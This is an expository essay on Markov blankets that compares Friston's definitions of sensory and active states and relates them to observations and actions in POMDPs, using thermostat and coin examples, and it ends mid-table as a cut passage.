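# Sensory and Active States: Dividing a Markov Blanket by Direction of Influence

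## Boundaries, influence and conditional independence

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates an inside from an outside. Once the values in the blanket are known, the state of the inside gives no further information about the state of the outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to describe the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. He divides the boundary into sensory states, which carry influence inward from the surroundings to the organism, and active states, which carry it outward. Andrew Critch later used a similar division in AI safety work to describe the interface between an agent and its environment. Throughout, E, S, A and M denote external, sensory, active and internal variables.

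The division between sensory and active states is harder to define mathematically than it seems from an animal, whose eyes and muscles are different organs. A Markov blanket is defined by conditional independence, which has no direction, whereas the division depends on whether influence runs inward or outward. Any definition of sensory and active states therefore has to combine a condition on probabilities with a condition on influence, and a system can meet one without meeting the other.

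### Conditional independence

Two variables X and Y are independent if knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if the same holds for someone who already knows Z:

p(X, Y | Z) = p(X | Z) p(Y | Z)

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a burglar alarm example adapted from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the Markov blanket in 1988. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have agreed to phone a homeowner if they hear the alarm. A call from Gloria makes a call from John more likely, because both respond to the same noise. But if the homeowner already knows that the alarm went off, Gloria's call doesn't change how likely John is to call.

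Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent. The alarm in the example responds to movement in the house and, occasionally, to a surge in the electricity supply. Surges and movement are independent, but once the alarm is ringing, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

Conditional mutual information puts a number on this. It measures how many bits X and Y share for someone who knows Z:

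I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) p(y | z) ) ]

The sum runs over all values of the three variables, and it equals zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Without Z the same formula gives ordinary mutual information, I(X; Y). Coin tosses show both of the effects from the alarm example:

- If X and Y are copies of one fair toss Z, then I(X; Y) = 1 bit and I(X; Y | Z) = 0.
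- If X and Y are separate fair tosses and Z records whether they match, then I(X; Y) = 0 and I(X; Y | Z) = 1 bit.

### Markov blankets in graphs

Pearl worked with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which every variable is a node and arrows run from "parents" to "children" without forming a loop. A node's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. In the alarm network, a burglar or the neighbour's cat can cause movement, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" is therefore burglar, cat, alarm and power surge. John phones when he hears the alarm, but his tinnitus sometimes makes him phone when nothing has rung, so the blanket of "John calls" is just the alarm and the tinnitus.

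The power surge belongs to the first blanket, even though no arrow joins it to movement, because knowing that the alarm rang makes its possible causes dependent on each other. Only knowing whether there was a surge removes that dependence. Parents somewhat resemble inputs and children somewhat resemble outputs, but a child's other parent, such as the surge, is neither.

Many authors also use "Markov blanket" more loosely, for any separating set of variables, however large, and keep "Markov boundary" for a minimal set, which no longer separates if any variable is removed. Bruineberg and colleagues define the blanket itself as minimal, while *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) treats the two terms as interchangeable. The looser meaning is the relevant one for an organism, where the aim is to find some set that separates a whole group of internal variables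 from everything else.

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes*, define the blanket in this way. Writing B for the blanket, they require that E and M be independent given B, and they list equivalent forms of the condition, among them p(E | B, M) = p(E | B) and p(M | B, E) = p(M | B). Exchange E and M and the requirement stays the same. Their smallest example has one external, one blanket and one internal variable with a joint Gaussian distribution, whose precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) is

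| | E | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **E** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **M** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For Gaussian variables, a zero in the precision matrix means that two variables are independent given all the others. The zeros in the corners therefore mean that E and M are independent given B, which makes B a blanket. Inverting the matrix shows that E and M still correlate when B is not given, with a coefficient of 1/3, or about 0.085 bits of mutual information. Swapping E and M leaves the matrix unchanged, so it does not show which of them is the organism, or whether B is a sense organ or a muscle.

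### Influence and time

To tell a sense organ from a muscle, one needs to know what influences what. Here, X influences Y if Y's next value or rate of change depends on X's present value. Statistical dependence is mutual, because I(X; Y) always equals I(Y; X). A thermometer's reading is as informative about a room's temperature as the temperature is about the reading. But influence can run in one direction only. For example, a match held under the thermometer's bulb changes the reading but leaves the room more or less as it was.

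Talk of "next values" calls for a model with time in it. In a Markov process the present state fixes the probabilities of the next state, and the earlier past adds nothing. When time is continuous, the usual model is a stochastic differential equation, which Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, writes in the form

rate of change of x = f(x) + ω

Here x is the state of the whole system, and f is the drift, which Friston calls the flow. The drift is the system's average motion in state x. The term ω is noise, which Friston assumes is Gaussian and independent from one moment to the next. If the noise acts on each variable separately and its strength does not depend on the state, the drift determines the arrows, and X influences Y when the part of f that moves Y depends on X.

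Many such systems settle into a steady state, a probability distribution over states that no longer changes with time, even though the system itself keeps moving. For example, suppose a variable drifts back towards zero at a rate k times its distance from zero, while noise adds variance at a rate σ². Its distribution settles into a bell curve with variance σ²/(2k). Da Costa and colleagues use the steady state to represent persistence, as when a bacterium keeps its form while its molecules move. They also give a formula for a family of drifts that share one Gaussian steady state. Different directions of influence can therefore produce the same distribution, so we cannot recover them from the distribution alone.

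The reverse inference, from missing arrows to independence, is safe in Pearl's networks because the rule about parents and children guarantees it. It is less safe in a system with feedback. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces how the literature on Friston's theory took intuitions from networks without loops and applied them to steady states. Bruineberg and colleagues make a related objection, that the usual picture of sensory and active states is not a Bayesian network because its arrows form a loop. They propose to call the inference tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary of an organism a "Friston blanket", and they argue that the second needs philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply.

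*The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply to them, argues that the two blankets are one construct in two settings, static inference and stochastic dynamics. That seems right about the formula, since both settings require the same conditional independence. But the rule for finding a blanket from the arrows does not automatically carry over.

### The proposal of 2013

The four groups of variables were in use before they were connected with Markov blankets. Friston, Breakspear and Deco (2012), in *Perception and self-organized instability*, listed hidden states of the world, sensory states, action and internal states as the ingredients of a model of perception. In that model, the modeller decides in advance where the agent's boundary lies and labels the variables accordingly.

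A year later Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, tried to derive the same four groups from the existence of a boundary. The paper opens with the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's question of how physics and chemistry can account for what happens inside a living organism. Friston answers that life is less remarkable than it looks, because much of what organisms do follows from their having a boundary. Most forces act over short distances, so distant parts of a system do not influence each other directly, and whatever lies between them forms a Markov blanket. The blanket then splits into sensory and active states.

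Friston also assumes ergodicity, meaning that the share of time the system spends in a state equals the probability of that state. From there he argues that the internal and active states will appear to infer what is going on outside and to act so as to keep the system intact. This is an early statement of what he calls the free energy principle, which holds that a system with a blanket will look as though it minimises free energy. Free energy here is a statistical quantity that sets an upper limit on how improbable the system's own states are.

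Informally, external states affect sensory states, sensory states affect internal states, internal states affect active states, and active states affect external states. External states do not directly affect active states, and internal states do not directly affect sensory states. The exact wording differs between papers, and the next section discusses the consequences. In Friston's example of a cell, the membrane, which is exposed to the surroundings, represents the sensory states. The actin filaments of the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding beneath the membrane, represent the active states. A blanket has to last longer than the momentary values of its variables. Friston's contrasting example is a candle flame, which has no blanket because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of interaction among its molecules almost at once.

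Friston uses the cell only as an illustration and offers no measurements of one. He does, however, simulate a "primordial soup" of 128 small subsystems, each with a position and an internal chemistry, which interact when they come close. He took the eight subsystems most strongly connected to the rest as internal and found their blanket with Pearl's rule. He then classed the blanket's members as sensory if external subsystems influenced them and active if not. The result resembled a cell, with sensory subsystems at the surface and active ones supporting them from beneath.

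Some of that resemblance comes from the method. When influence reaches only a short distance, an element that the outside does not influence will tend to lie further in, whatever its function. Coupling by distance is also mutual, so the soup had one-way influence only because Friston had picked a third of the subsystems at random and stopped them from affecting their neighbours' chemistry. He later did the same to the sensory, active and internal subsystems, one group at a time, and the structure fell apart each time. This is decent evidence that chemical interaction held the cluster together, but weaker evidence for dividing the blanket, because blocking any of the three groups had the same effect.

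By 2019 Friston had widened the question from life to all things, asking what distinguishes any "thing" from everything else. In his monograph of that year, he concedes that the partition into active and sensory states "may sound a bit arbitrary", but defends it as the smallest set of independencies that lets us talk about things with states of their own.

### A heated room

A room with a thermostat has all four kinds of variable and is simple enough to check by hand. E is the temperature of the room and S is the reading of a thermometer on the wall. M is a number in the controller's memory, a running average of recent readings, and A is the output of a heater. Four arrows connect them:

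- from E to S, because the air warms or cools the thermometer;
- from S to M, because each new reading updates the average;
- from M to A, because the controller sets the heater according to the average;
- from A to E, because the heater warms the room.

Each variable also depends on its own previous value and on some noise, such as draughts in the room or jitter in the thermometer. No arrow joins E and M. The room affects the heater only through the controller, and the controller affects the thermometer only through the room. The candidate blanket consists of S, its sensory part, and A, its active part.

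Suppose the thermometer is noisy. The average in memory may then be a better guide to the temperature than the latest reading, so someone who knows the current S and A could still learn something about E from M. In that case S and A do not form a blanket in the strict sense, even though every arrow is where it should be. Or suppose the heater is a hot-water radiator. It gives off less heat in a warm room than in a cold one, so if A stands for heat output, E influences A directly, and A is no longer active in the informal sense above. This problem does not arise if A stands for the position of the valve. These cases raise the question of whether the division is well defined: whether the arrows and the independencies agree, whether every blanket variable gets exactly one label, and how far the labels depend on the chosen description of the system.

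The other question is whether the division, where it is well defined, describes an agent. In the heated room, influence runs in a loop, so one can just as well treat the room as the inside and the controller as the outside. The heater's state then becomes sensory and the thermometer's becomes active. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) are sympathetic to Friston's theory, but they acknowledge in *The Markov blankets of life* that it also covers coupled pendulums, which hardly anyone would call autonomous. Friston points out that an animal's blanket encloses the blankets of its organs, which enclose those of cells and of their nuclei, and he asks whether this would mean that lifelike behaviour is everywhere. For sensory and active states to serve as observations and actions do in standard models of decision-making, such as the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), something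 has to distinguish the controller from the room.

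## Three definitions of sensory and active states

Friston and his collaborators define sensory and active states in at least three ways. The first is based on which blanket variables the external states influence. The second specifies which influences must be absent. The third uses the steady-state distribution instead of influence, and places one Markov boundary around another. All three fit Friston's picture of a cell, and the literature often switches between them without comment. For other systems, including the heated room, the definitions can give different labels or none.

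### Children of the external states

In his 2019 monograph, Friston takes a blanket as given and divides it according to whether each variable is a child, in Pearl's sense, of the external states. A blanket variable is sensory if some external variable influences it, and active if none does. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) repeats the rule in almost the same words.

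This child rule classifies every blanket variable, because each one either is or is not a child of E. But it doesn't use the internal states, and "active" just means "not a child of E". Suppose the heated room also has a clock that resets the controller's memory every night. The clock influences M, so Pearl's rule puts it in the blanket as a parent of M. Neither the room nor the controller influences the clock. The child rule therefore makes the clock an active state, although it affects the room only through the controller.

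Right after stating the rule, Friston gives a stronger description of the two groups. He writes that sensory states influence the internal states but are not influenced by them, and that active states influence the external states but are not influenced by them. *Knowing one's place*, a 2015 paper, puts the same two statements side by side. The stronger description does not follow from the rule, because a child of E can also be a child of M, and the clock shows that a blanket variable that E does not influence need not influence E either.

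### Four equations and four forbidden arrows

Other papers turn the missing influences into the definition itself. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) defines the blanket by the absence of two connections, from internal to sensory states and from external to active states. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, write the whole arrangement as four equations:

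- rate of change of E = f_E(E, S, A) + ω_E
- rate of change of S = f_S(E, S, A) + ω_S
- rate of change of A = f_A(S, A, M) + ω_A
- rate of change of M = f_M(S, A, M) + ω_M

The brackets after each f list everything that part of the drift may depend on, and the four noise terms are independent of one another. M does not appear in the equations for E and S, and E does not appear in those for A and M. The equations therefore forbid four arrows:

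- from E to M;
- from M to E;
- from E to A;
- from M to S.

Twelve arrows are possible between four groups, so ruling out four leaves eight. The heated room uses only four of these. The other four allow sensory states to influence external states, active states to influence internal states, and sensory and active states to influence each other. In later work, *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues single out "strange" particles, whose active states influence the internal states only through the sensory states. They suggest that these particles may be the right kind for describing sentient behaviour.

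The equations permit the eight arrows but require none of them. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) notes that the structure still holds if a system loses dependencies, but not if it gains them (strictly, only gaining a forbidden one breaks it). The child rule lacks this stability. If a sensory variable loses its arrow from E but stays in the blanket, it becomes active under the child rule, while the four equations still allow it to be sensory.

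Verbal definitions are often stricter than the equations beside them. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, use the same form of drift, but their verbal definition also requires sensory states to affect M, and active states to respond to M and affect E. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, draw a simple cell in which the membrane has no direct coupling to the interior and the filaments have none to the surroundings. If "affect" means direct influence, this cell may not meet the stricter definition. One sentence in the 2020 paper also swaps the two names, apparently by mistake, since the figure has them as usual.

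*Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) instead defines sensory and active states by what they influence. Active states influence the external states, and sensory states influence the internal ones. Under this definition, the clock is sensory, and a variable that influences both internal and external states is both sensory and active.

Friston calls A and M together the autonomous states because the external states do not influence them directly. The name suggests more independence than the definition requires, since S can influence them freely. The grouping matters to him because the drift of A and M depends only on S, A and M. He can therefore describe their motion as if it minimised a quantity computed from the system's own states, which is how free energy enters the theory.

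The grouping also makes the equations easier to remember. E and S form the outer half of the system, and A and M form the inner half. The outer half influences the inner half only through S, and the inner half influences the outer half only through A. The forbidden arrows are therefore those from E to the inner half and from M to the outer half.

### Why two sets, and acting through sense organs

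Friston and colleagues argue that the blanket must be divided into at least two sets to allow directed influence between it and its two sides without destroying the required independencies. If an undivided blanket exchanged influence with both sides, arrows from E and M could meet at the same variable. With two sets, arrows from E can end only in S, and arrows from M only in A, while both S and A can still influence either side.

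They also say that a creature can act on its world through its sense organs. Muscles, secretory organs and the filaments of the cytoskeleton often lie beneath a sensory surface such as the skin. When a hand pushes a door, the influence runs from M to A to S to E, and every step is among the eight permitted arrows. Influence can also run inward through an active state, from E to S to A to M.

This is reasonable as biology, but it changes what the word "sensory" means. Under the four equations, a sensory state is one that the internal states do not influence directly, but it can still account for most of the system's influence on the outside world.

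### Nested boundaries

The same paper also defines sensory and active states without arrows. This definition starts from a chosen set of internal states. The active states are the Markov boundary, or minimal separating set, of the internal states. The sensory states are the Markov boundary of the internal and active states together. All remaining states are external. Da Costa (2023) repeats this construction in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*.

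For Gaussian variables, one can read both boundaries from the precision matrix. (For other distributions, the authors use the second derivatives of −ln p, where p is the steady-state density.) Here is a matrix for four variables, which have neutral names for now:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **X** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Y** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Z** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

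Suppose Z is internal. Apart from the diagonal, the only nonzero entry in its row is the one for Y, so Y is active. Y and Z together have a nonzero entry with X but not with W, so X is sensory and W is external. If W is internal instead, X is active and Y is sensory, because the matrix is the same with the variables in reverse order.

The direction of peeling can matter even when everyone agrees which side is inside. In the previous section's three-variable matrix, a single variable B separated E from M. If we peel outward from M, the first layer is B, so B is active. The next layer is E, which becomes "sensory", leaving nothing external. If we instead peel inward from E and call the outermost layer sensory, B is sensory and M becomes "active", leaving nothing internal.

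An assumption called sparse coupling connects these layers with arrows: if one variable does not influence another, the two are conditionally independent given the rest, even if the second does influence the first. Under this assumption, the missing arrow from M to S keeps S out of the boundary of M, and the nested labels can match those of the four equations. The assumption is closely tied to the separate question of whether the four equations produce a steady-state blanket at all.

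### Four kinds of blanket variable

Two questions sort the blanket variables for any definition that uses arrows: does E influence the variable, and does M?

| Does E influence it? | Does M influence it? | Child rule | Four equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Sensory | Sensory |
| No | Yes | Active | Active |
| Yes | Yes | Sensory | No label |
| No | No | Active | Either label |

The nested definition has no column because the answers do not determine its labels. Under this definition, a variable is active if it still depends on M once all the others are known. A variable that M influences usually meets this condition, whether or not E influences it too. But a variable that influences M and is not influenced by it, such as a thermometer, can also meet the condition.

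The clock belongs in the bottom row. The four equations allow it in S because M does not influence it, and in A because E does not. Each such variable doubles the number of permitted labellings, so ten allow 1,024. This ambiguity is mostly harmless because any convention will resolve it, but the third row is a harder problem.

### Mixed variables

A mixed variable is a blanket variable that both E and M influence directly. It fits none of the groups in the four equations, because M cannot directly influence E or S, and E cannot directly influence A or M. A wall between two rooms is an everyday example, because the air on each side warms or cools it.

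Mixed variables do not always spoil a blanket. Take the three variables E, B and M again and let them drift as follows, with independent noise that adds variance to each at a rate of 2:

- rate of change of E = −2E − B + ω_E
- rate of change of B = −E − 2B − M + ω_B
- rate of change of M = −B − 2M + ω_M

The steady state of this system has the same precision matrix as in the previous section, so B is a steady-state blanket, but both sides influence it. B is sensory under the child rule, active when we peel outward from M, and unlabeled under the four equations.

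The argument against mixed variables is that knowing their history makes E and M dependent. Suppose we know B at two successive moments. Its change depends on both E and M, so if the change was large and E does not explain it, M becomes a more likely explanation. In the same way, two coin tosses become dependent once we know whether they match. The four equations rule this out because each rate of change depends on E or on M, but never on both. The histories of E and M are therefore independent once we know the blanket's whole history and the initial states. Da Costa now considers this path blanket the proper way to define a boundary, and on that view there is good reason to ban mixed variables.

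Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, gives an example of the same effect. He simulated a chemical reaction whose spots grow, compete for a substrate and divide, and he took the diffusive flux of two chemicals across each spot's edge as the blanket. In all of about 96,000 observations, the substrate flowed in and the product of the reaction flowed out. Both fluxes are mixed, rather than the inflow being sensory and the outflow active, because a diffusive flux depends on the concentrations on both sides of the edge. Pearson adds that the directions nearly follow from how he picked out the spots.

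Pearson then measured the mutual information between the interior of a spot and a ring just outside it, which was 0.075 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Conditioning on the fluxes raised it to 0.130 nats, while conditioning on the concentrations at the edge lowered it to 0.061. He attributes the rise to the fluxes being a common effect of inside and outside. That seems right, although a flux is not quite like B, because he computes it from the two sides at one moment and it has no drift of its own. His inside and outside are also averages over regions, so the result does not exclude a finer blanket.

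A mixed variable can always be eliminated by redrawing the boundary. The new boundary starts from a bipartition, which is any division of all the variables into an outer and an inner half. An outer variable is then called sensory if it directly influences the inner half, and an inner variable is called active if it directly influences the outer half. Every arrow that crosses between the halves therefore starts at a sensory or active variable, so none of the forbidden arrows can occur.

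However, this division may leave few internal or external variables. Putting B in the inner half makes E sensory and leaves nothing external, while putting B in the outer half makes M active and leaves nothing internal. Satisfying the four equations therefore establishes little unless some variables remain that are neither sensory nor active.

### The heated room under each definition

The heated room needs some numbers before the nested definition can apply to it. Measure each variable as a deviation from its long-run average, and let each return to that average at a rate of 1. Give every arrow a strength of 1, with a minus sign from M to A because the controller turns the heater down when recent readings are high. As before, let independent noise add variance to each variable at a rate of 2:

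- rate of change of E = −E + A + ω_E
- rate of change of S = −S + E + ω_S
- rate of change of A = −A − M + ω_A
- rate of change of M = −M + S + ω_M

The child rule and the four equations give the same labels here. The room influences the thermometer and not the heater, so the child rule makes S sensory and A active. These labels also satisfy the four equations, because none of the forbidden arrows occurs. The opposite labels would violate the equations, because E influences S and M influences A.

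The steady state has this precision matrix:

| | E | S | A | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E** | 1 | −½ | −½ | 0 |
| **S** | −½ | 1 | 0 | −½ |
| **A** | −½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| **M** | 0 | −½ | ½ | 1 |

The zero entry for E and M means that S and A form a steady-state blanket. In this evenly balanced room, E and M are also uncorrelated before we condition on anything. But M has nonzero entries with both S and A, so both belong to its Markov boundary. The nested definition therefore makes the thermometer an active state along with the heater. The boundary of M, S and A together is E, so the room temperature becomes the sensory state and nothing is external.

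The reason is that sparse coupling fails. M does not influence S, yet the two remain dependent given the others, because S influences M. The derivation of sparse coupling excludes systems in which nonzero terms cancel, and this room is such a system. Its average motion has a circulating part, the solenoidal flow, and a part that heads towards more probable states. These contribute −½ and +½ to the influence of M on S, so they cancel. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) mention a loop of exactly this shape as an exception to their own conditions. The exception is awkward because this loop is the standard informal picture of sensory and active states.

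The zero partial correlation between E and M (their correlation once S and A are known) is also fragile. It becomes about 0.04 if we double the rate at which noise adds variance to the thermometer, as in the noisy thermometer case from the previous section. Strictly applied, the nested definition then puts the room, the thermometer and the heater all in the boundary of M. All three become active, leaving no sensory or external states.

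Now suppose the heater stands close to the thermometer and warms it directly, with half the strength of the other arrows. The equation for the thermometer becomes

rate of change of S = −S + E + ½A + ω_S

With the original noise levels, E and M have a partial correlation of about −0.006. That is tiny, but the nested definition has no threshold, so it again classifies the other three variables as active.

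The child rule and the four equations still assign the same labels, because the new arrow, from A to S, is one of the eight permitted and the room still influences the thermometer but not the heater. The controller can now affect its own reading without going through the room, but only through the heater. If the controller's own circuitry warmed the thermometer instead, the new arrow would run from M to S, and the thermometer would be a mixed variable. The child rule would still label it sensory, but the four equations would not label it.

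## Observations and actions in a POMDP

Control theorists and AI researchers formalized the interface between an agent and its environment long before Friston divided the Markov blanket. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent acts on a hidden state that it sees only through observations. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965. Observations correspond naturally to sensory states and actions to active states, with similar directions of influence. The conditional independencies correspond less well, because an agent that remembers something useful about its environment usually has a path blanket but no steady-state blanket.

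### The model and the agent

Textbooks usually write S for the hidden state. To keep one notation, E is the hidden state here, S the observation, A the action and M the agent's memory, with a subscript for the time step. A POMDP consists of:

- sets of possible hidden states, actions and observations;
- the probability p(E₁) of each initial hidden state;
- transition probabilities p(Eₜ₊₁ | Eₜ, Aₜ), which describe how the hidden state changes after each action;
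- observation probabilities p(Sₜ | Eₜ), which describe what the agent sees in each hidden state;
- a reward r(Eₜ, Aₜ), a number that measures how good it is to take that action in that state.

The agent's task is to maximise the expected total reward, either over a fixed number of steps or with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

The agent itself is not part of the POMDP. It has a memory, which it updates according to p(Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Sₜ), and a policy p(Aₜ | Mₜ), which gives the probability of each action for each state of the memory. The memory may hold every past observation and action, or only the latest observation. It may also hold a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state in the light of everything so far. After taking action a and observing s, the agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

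new belief in e′ ∝ p(s | e′) × Σ p(e′ | e, a) × (old belief in e)

The sum runs over all previous states e, and the agent scales the results so that they add up to 1. An agent that keeps this belief can discard the history, because the belief contains all the information from it that matters for choosing actions well.

### Two steps, arrow by arrow

The heated room becomes a POMDP if we look at it once a minute and add a reward, such as one that falls as the temperature moves away from 20 degrees. Two minutes then contain these influences, in order:

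1. The temperature E₁ influences the reading S₁.
2. The reading S₁ influences the memory M₁.
3. The memory M₁ influences the heater setting A₁.
4. E₁ and A₁ influence the next temperature, E₂.
5. E₂ influences the next reading, S₂.
6. M₁, A₁ and S₂ influence the updated memory, M₂.
7. M₂ influences the next heater setting, A₂.

None of the four forbidden arrows appears. The memory update and the policy do not take the hidden state as an input, which rules out arrows from E to M and from E to A. The transition and observation probabilities do not take the memory as an input, which rules out arrows from M to E and from M to S. The eight permitted arrows compare with the POMDP as follows:

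| Permitted arrow | Where it appears in the POMDP or the agent |
|---|---|
| E → S | Observation probabilities |
| S → M | Memory update |
| M → A | Policy |
| A → E | Transition probabilities |
| A → M | Memory update, if the agent keeps track of its own actions |
| A → S | Observation probabilities, in versions where they also depend on the last action |
| S → A | Policy, if it uses the latest observation directly |
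| S → E | Nowhere |

The difference in the last row is real, because an observation in a POMDP is only a readout and does not itself act back on the world. Friston's example of acting through a sensory surface, as when a hand pushes a door, therefore has no direct translation. The modeller would have to make the skin part of the hidden state and treat the observation as a readout of it.

### What the POMDP takes for granted

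The modeller specifies a POMDP's observations and actions at the outset, so there is no blanket to find and no mixed variable to classify. Work on active inference, Friston's account of perception and action as inference, often identifies this interface of observations and actions with a Markov blanket. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) describes the environment as a POMDP and places a body between it and the brain. The body's sensors and actuators form the interface, which the paper calls a "Friston blanket", the term that Bruineberg and colleagues proposed.

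A POMDP also fixes the order of moves. The agent observes, updates its memory and acts, and then the hidden state changes. In Friston's four equations, all four variables change at once. The difference matters if we describe the room only by its values at the end of each minute. E₁ influences E₂, which influences S₂, then M₂ and A₂, all within one minute. The temperature then directly influences both the memory and the heater in this description, which adds two of the forbidden arrows. We can avoid them by treating every move as a separate time step, or by delaying each influence by one step. *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses such delays in a discrete version of the four equations, where all four variables update together from their previous values.

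A third assumption is that actions are free choices. The transition probabilities cover every combination of hidden state and action, including actions that the agent never takes, so we can replace the policy with any other and ask what would happen. In the four equations, the drift of A is part of the same physics as the rest, and there is no separate policy. The equations do describe how E would respond to unusual values of A, but they don't identify A as the variable that someone chooses.

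The reward has no counterpart in the division of a blanket. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) defines a POMDP without a reward and instead gives the agent a preferred distribution over states or observations. It notes that we can recover the usual definition by treating each observation as a pair of an ordinary observation and a reward. The reward is then part of S and has the same arrows as a thermometer reading. The labels S and A do not record that the agent seeks high rewards but not high readings, which is a fact about its policy or preferences.

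### Splitting a record into two parts

Suppose we know nothing about the hidden state or the memory and have only a record of observations and actions. With enough repetitions, the record gives us a joint distribution over s₁, a₁, s₂ and a₂. The chain rule of probability lets us write any such distribution one variable at a time:

p(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂) = p(s₁) × p(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × p(a₂ | s₁, a₁, s₂)

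Two of these factors give probabilities of observations, and two give probabilities of actions. Grouping them accordingly gives an environment part and a policy part:

- environment part = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁)
- policy part = p(a₁ | s₁) × p(a₂ | s₁, a₁, s₂)

For a longer record, the same grouping gives

- p(s ‖ a) = ∏ p(sₜ | s₁…sₜ₋₁, a₁…aₜ₋₁)
- p(a ‖ s) = ∏ p(aₜ | s₁…sₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

Each product runs over all time steps t, and multiplying the two products gives the joint distribution. The double bar stands for causal conditioning, which Gerhard Kramer introduced in 1998. Each term depends only on what came before it, whereas ordinary conditioning would use the whole other sequence, including its future.

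For example, suppose it rains on half of all mornings, and a commuter takes her umbrella exactly when it rains. Given that she took the umbrella, the ordinary probability of rain is 1, but the causally conditioned probability is still ½ because she took the umbrella after it rained. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses the split for a decision process in which the agent sees the state itself. It contrasts this with the ordinary decomposition, p(actions | states) × p(states), in which the probabilities of the states already depend on how the agent behaves, so neither factor describes only the agent or only the environment.

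The derivation does not depend on where the record came from. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) points out that causal conditioning gives an alternative factorisation of the joint probability. The two parts can also easily be turned into a POMDP and an agent. If the hidden state is the whole record so far and the observation reveals its latest entry, the environment part supplies the transition probabilities. If the agent's memory also holds the whole record, the policy part supplies its policy. Some histories never occur, so the record does not determine what would follow them, and we can choose those probabilities freely. Every record therefore has a POMDP reading, so recorded behaviour alone can never rule one out.

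This makes the reading easy to apply, but it can be wrong about the influences. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it. The agent glimpses the coin through an unnoticed gap and calls heads or tails (a₁), and then the coin is uncovered (s₂). In the record, s₂ always matches a₁, so the factorisation gives a policy that calls at random and an environment that makes the coin match the call. In reality, E influenced A directly, which is one of the forbidden arrows, and A influenced nothing. An experiment would settle this by making the agent call heads and checking whether the coin then always shows heads.

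Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, explains when causal conditioning does predict the results of such experiments. The events must have a fixed order, and each variable must depend only on earlier variables and on a disturbance that is independent of everything before it. Causal conditioning then agrees with Pearl's rule for interventions, which removes the usual causes of a variable and sets its value directly. The covered coin violates these conditions because it influences both the call and the later observation but does not appear in the record. Raginsky also notes that factoring a distribution along a different order of events would give different causal conditionals.

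The information theorist James Massey had introduced a related quantity in 1990, directed information, which measures the flow in each direction in bits. When each observation comes before the action of the same step, the two flows are

- inward = Σ I(s₁…sₜ ; aₜ | a₁…aₜ₋₁)
- outward = Σ I(a₁…aₜ₋₁ ; sₜ | s₁…sₜ₋₁)

The inward and outward flows of directed information add up to the ordinary mutual information between the two sequences. The commuter's record has one bit of inward flow and no outward flow, as we would expect. But the coin record has one bit of outward flow, although the call had no effect on the coin. Directed information therefore measures how much one sequence helps predict the other, which need not be influence in the sense used here.

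The order of moves matters for these sums too. *Causal conditioning and instantaneous coupling in causality graphs* (2012) explains that Massey's measure also counts exchange within a time step. If both directions count the same step, their sum exceeds the mutual information. The conventions are easy to mix up. For example, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes the current step in its sum for directed information but omits it from the causal conditioning.

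The factorisation does not determine which part belongs to the agent. If we exchange the inside and the outside of the heated room, the environment and the policy swap roles. The only formal change is that the room acts once before it has observed anything, and we can remove that by starting the record one move later. A reward would break the symmetry, but someone has to supply it. Whether it makes sense to interpret a system as solving a POMDP, and so as having aims, is a further question.

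### What a remembering agent does to the blanket

So far the POMDP matches Friston's directions of influence, but S and A may still not form a steady-state blanket. That requires M and E to be independent given the values of S and A at the same moment, and even an agent with a very simple memory can violate this condition.

Let E be 0 or 1 with equal probability and never change. At each step, S matches E except for an independent 20% chance of error. M stores the previous value of S. We look at the variables after a new reading has arrived but before it replaces the old one in M. There is no action, so S alone is the candidate blanket.

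If S is 1, the probability that E is 1 is 0.8. But someone who also knows M can do better:

| Current reading S | Stored reading M | Probability that E is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not known | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

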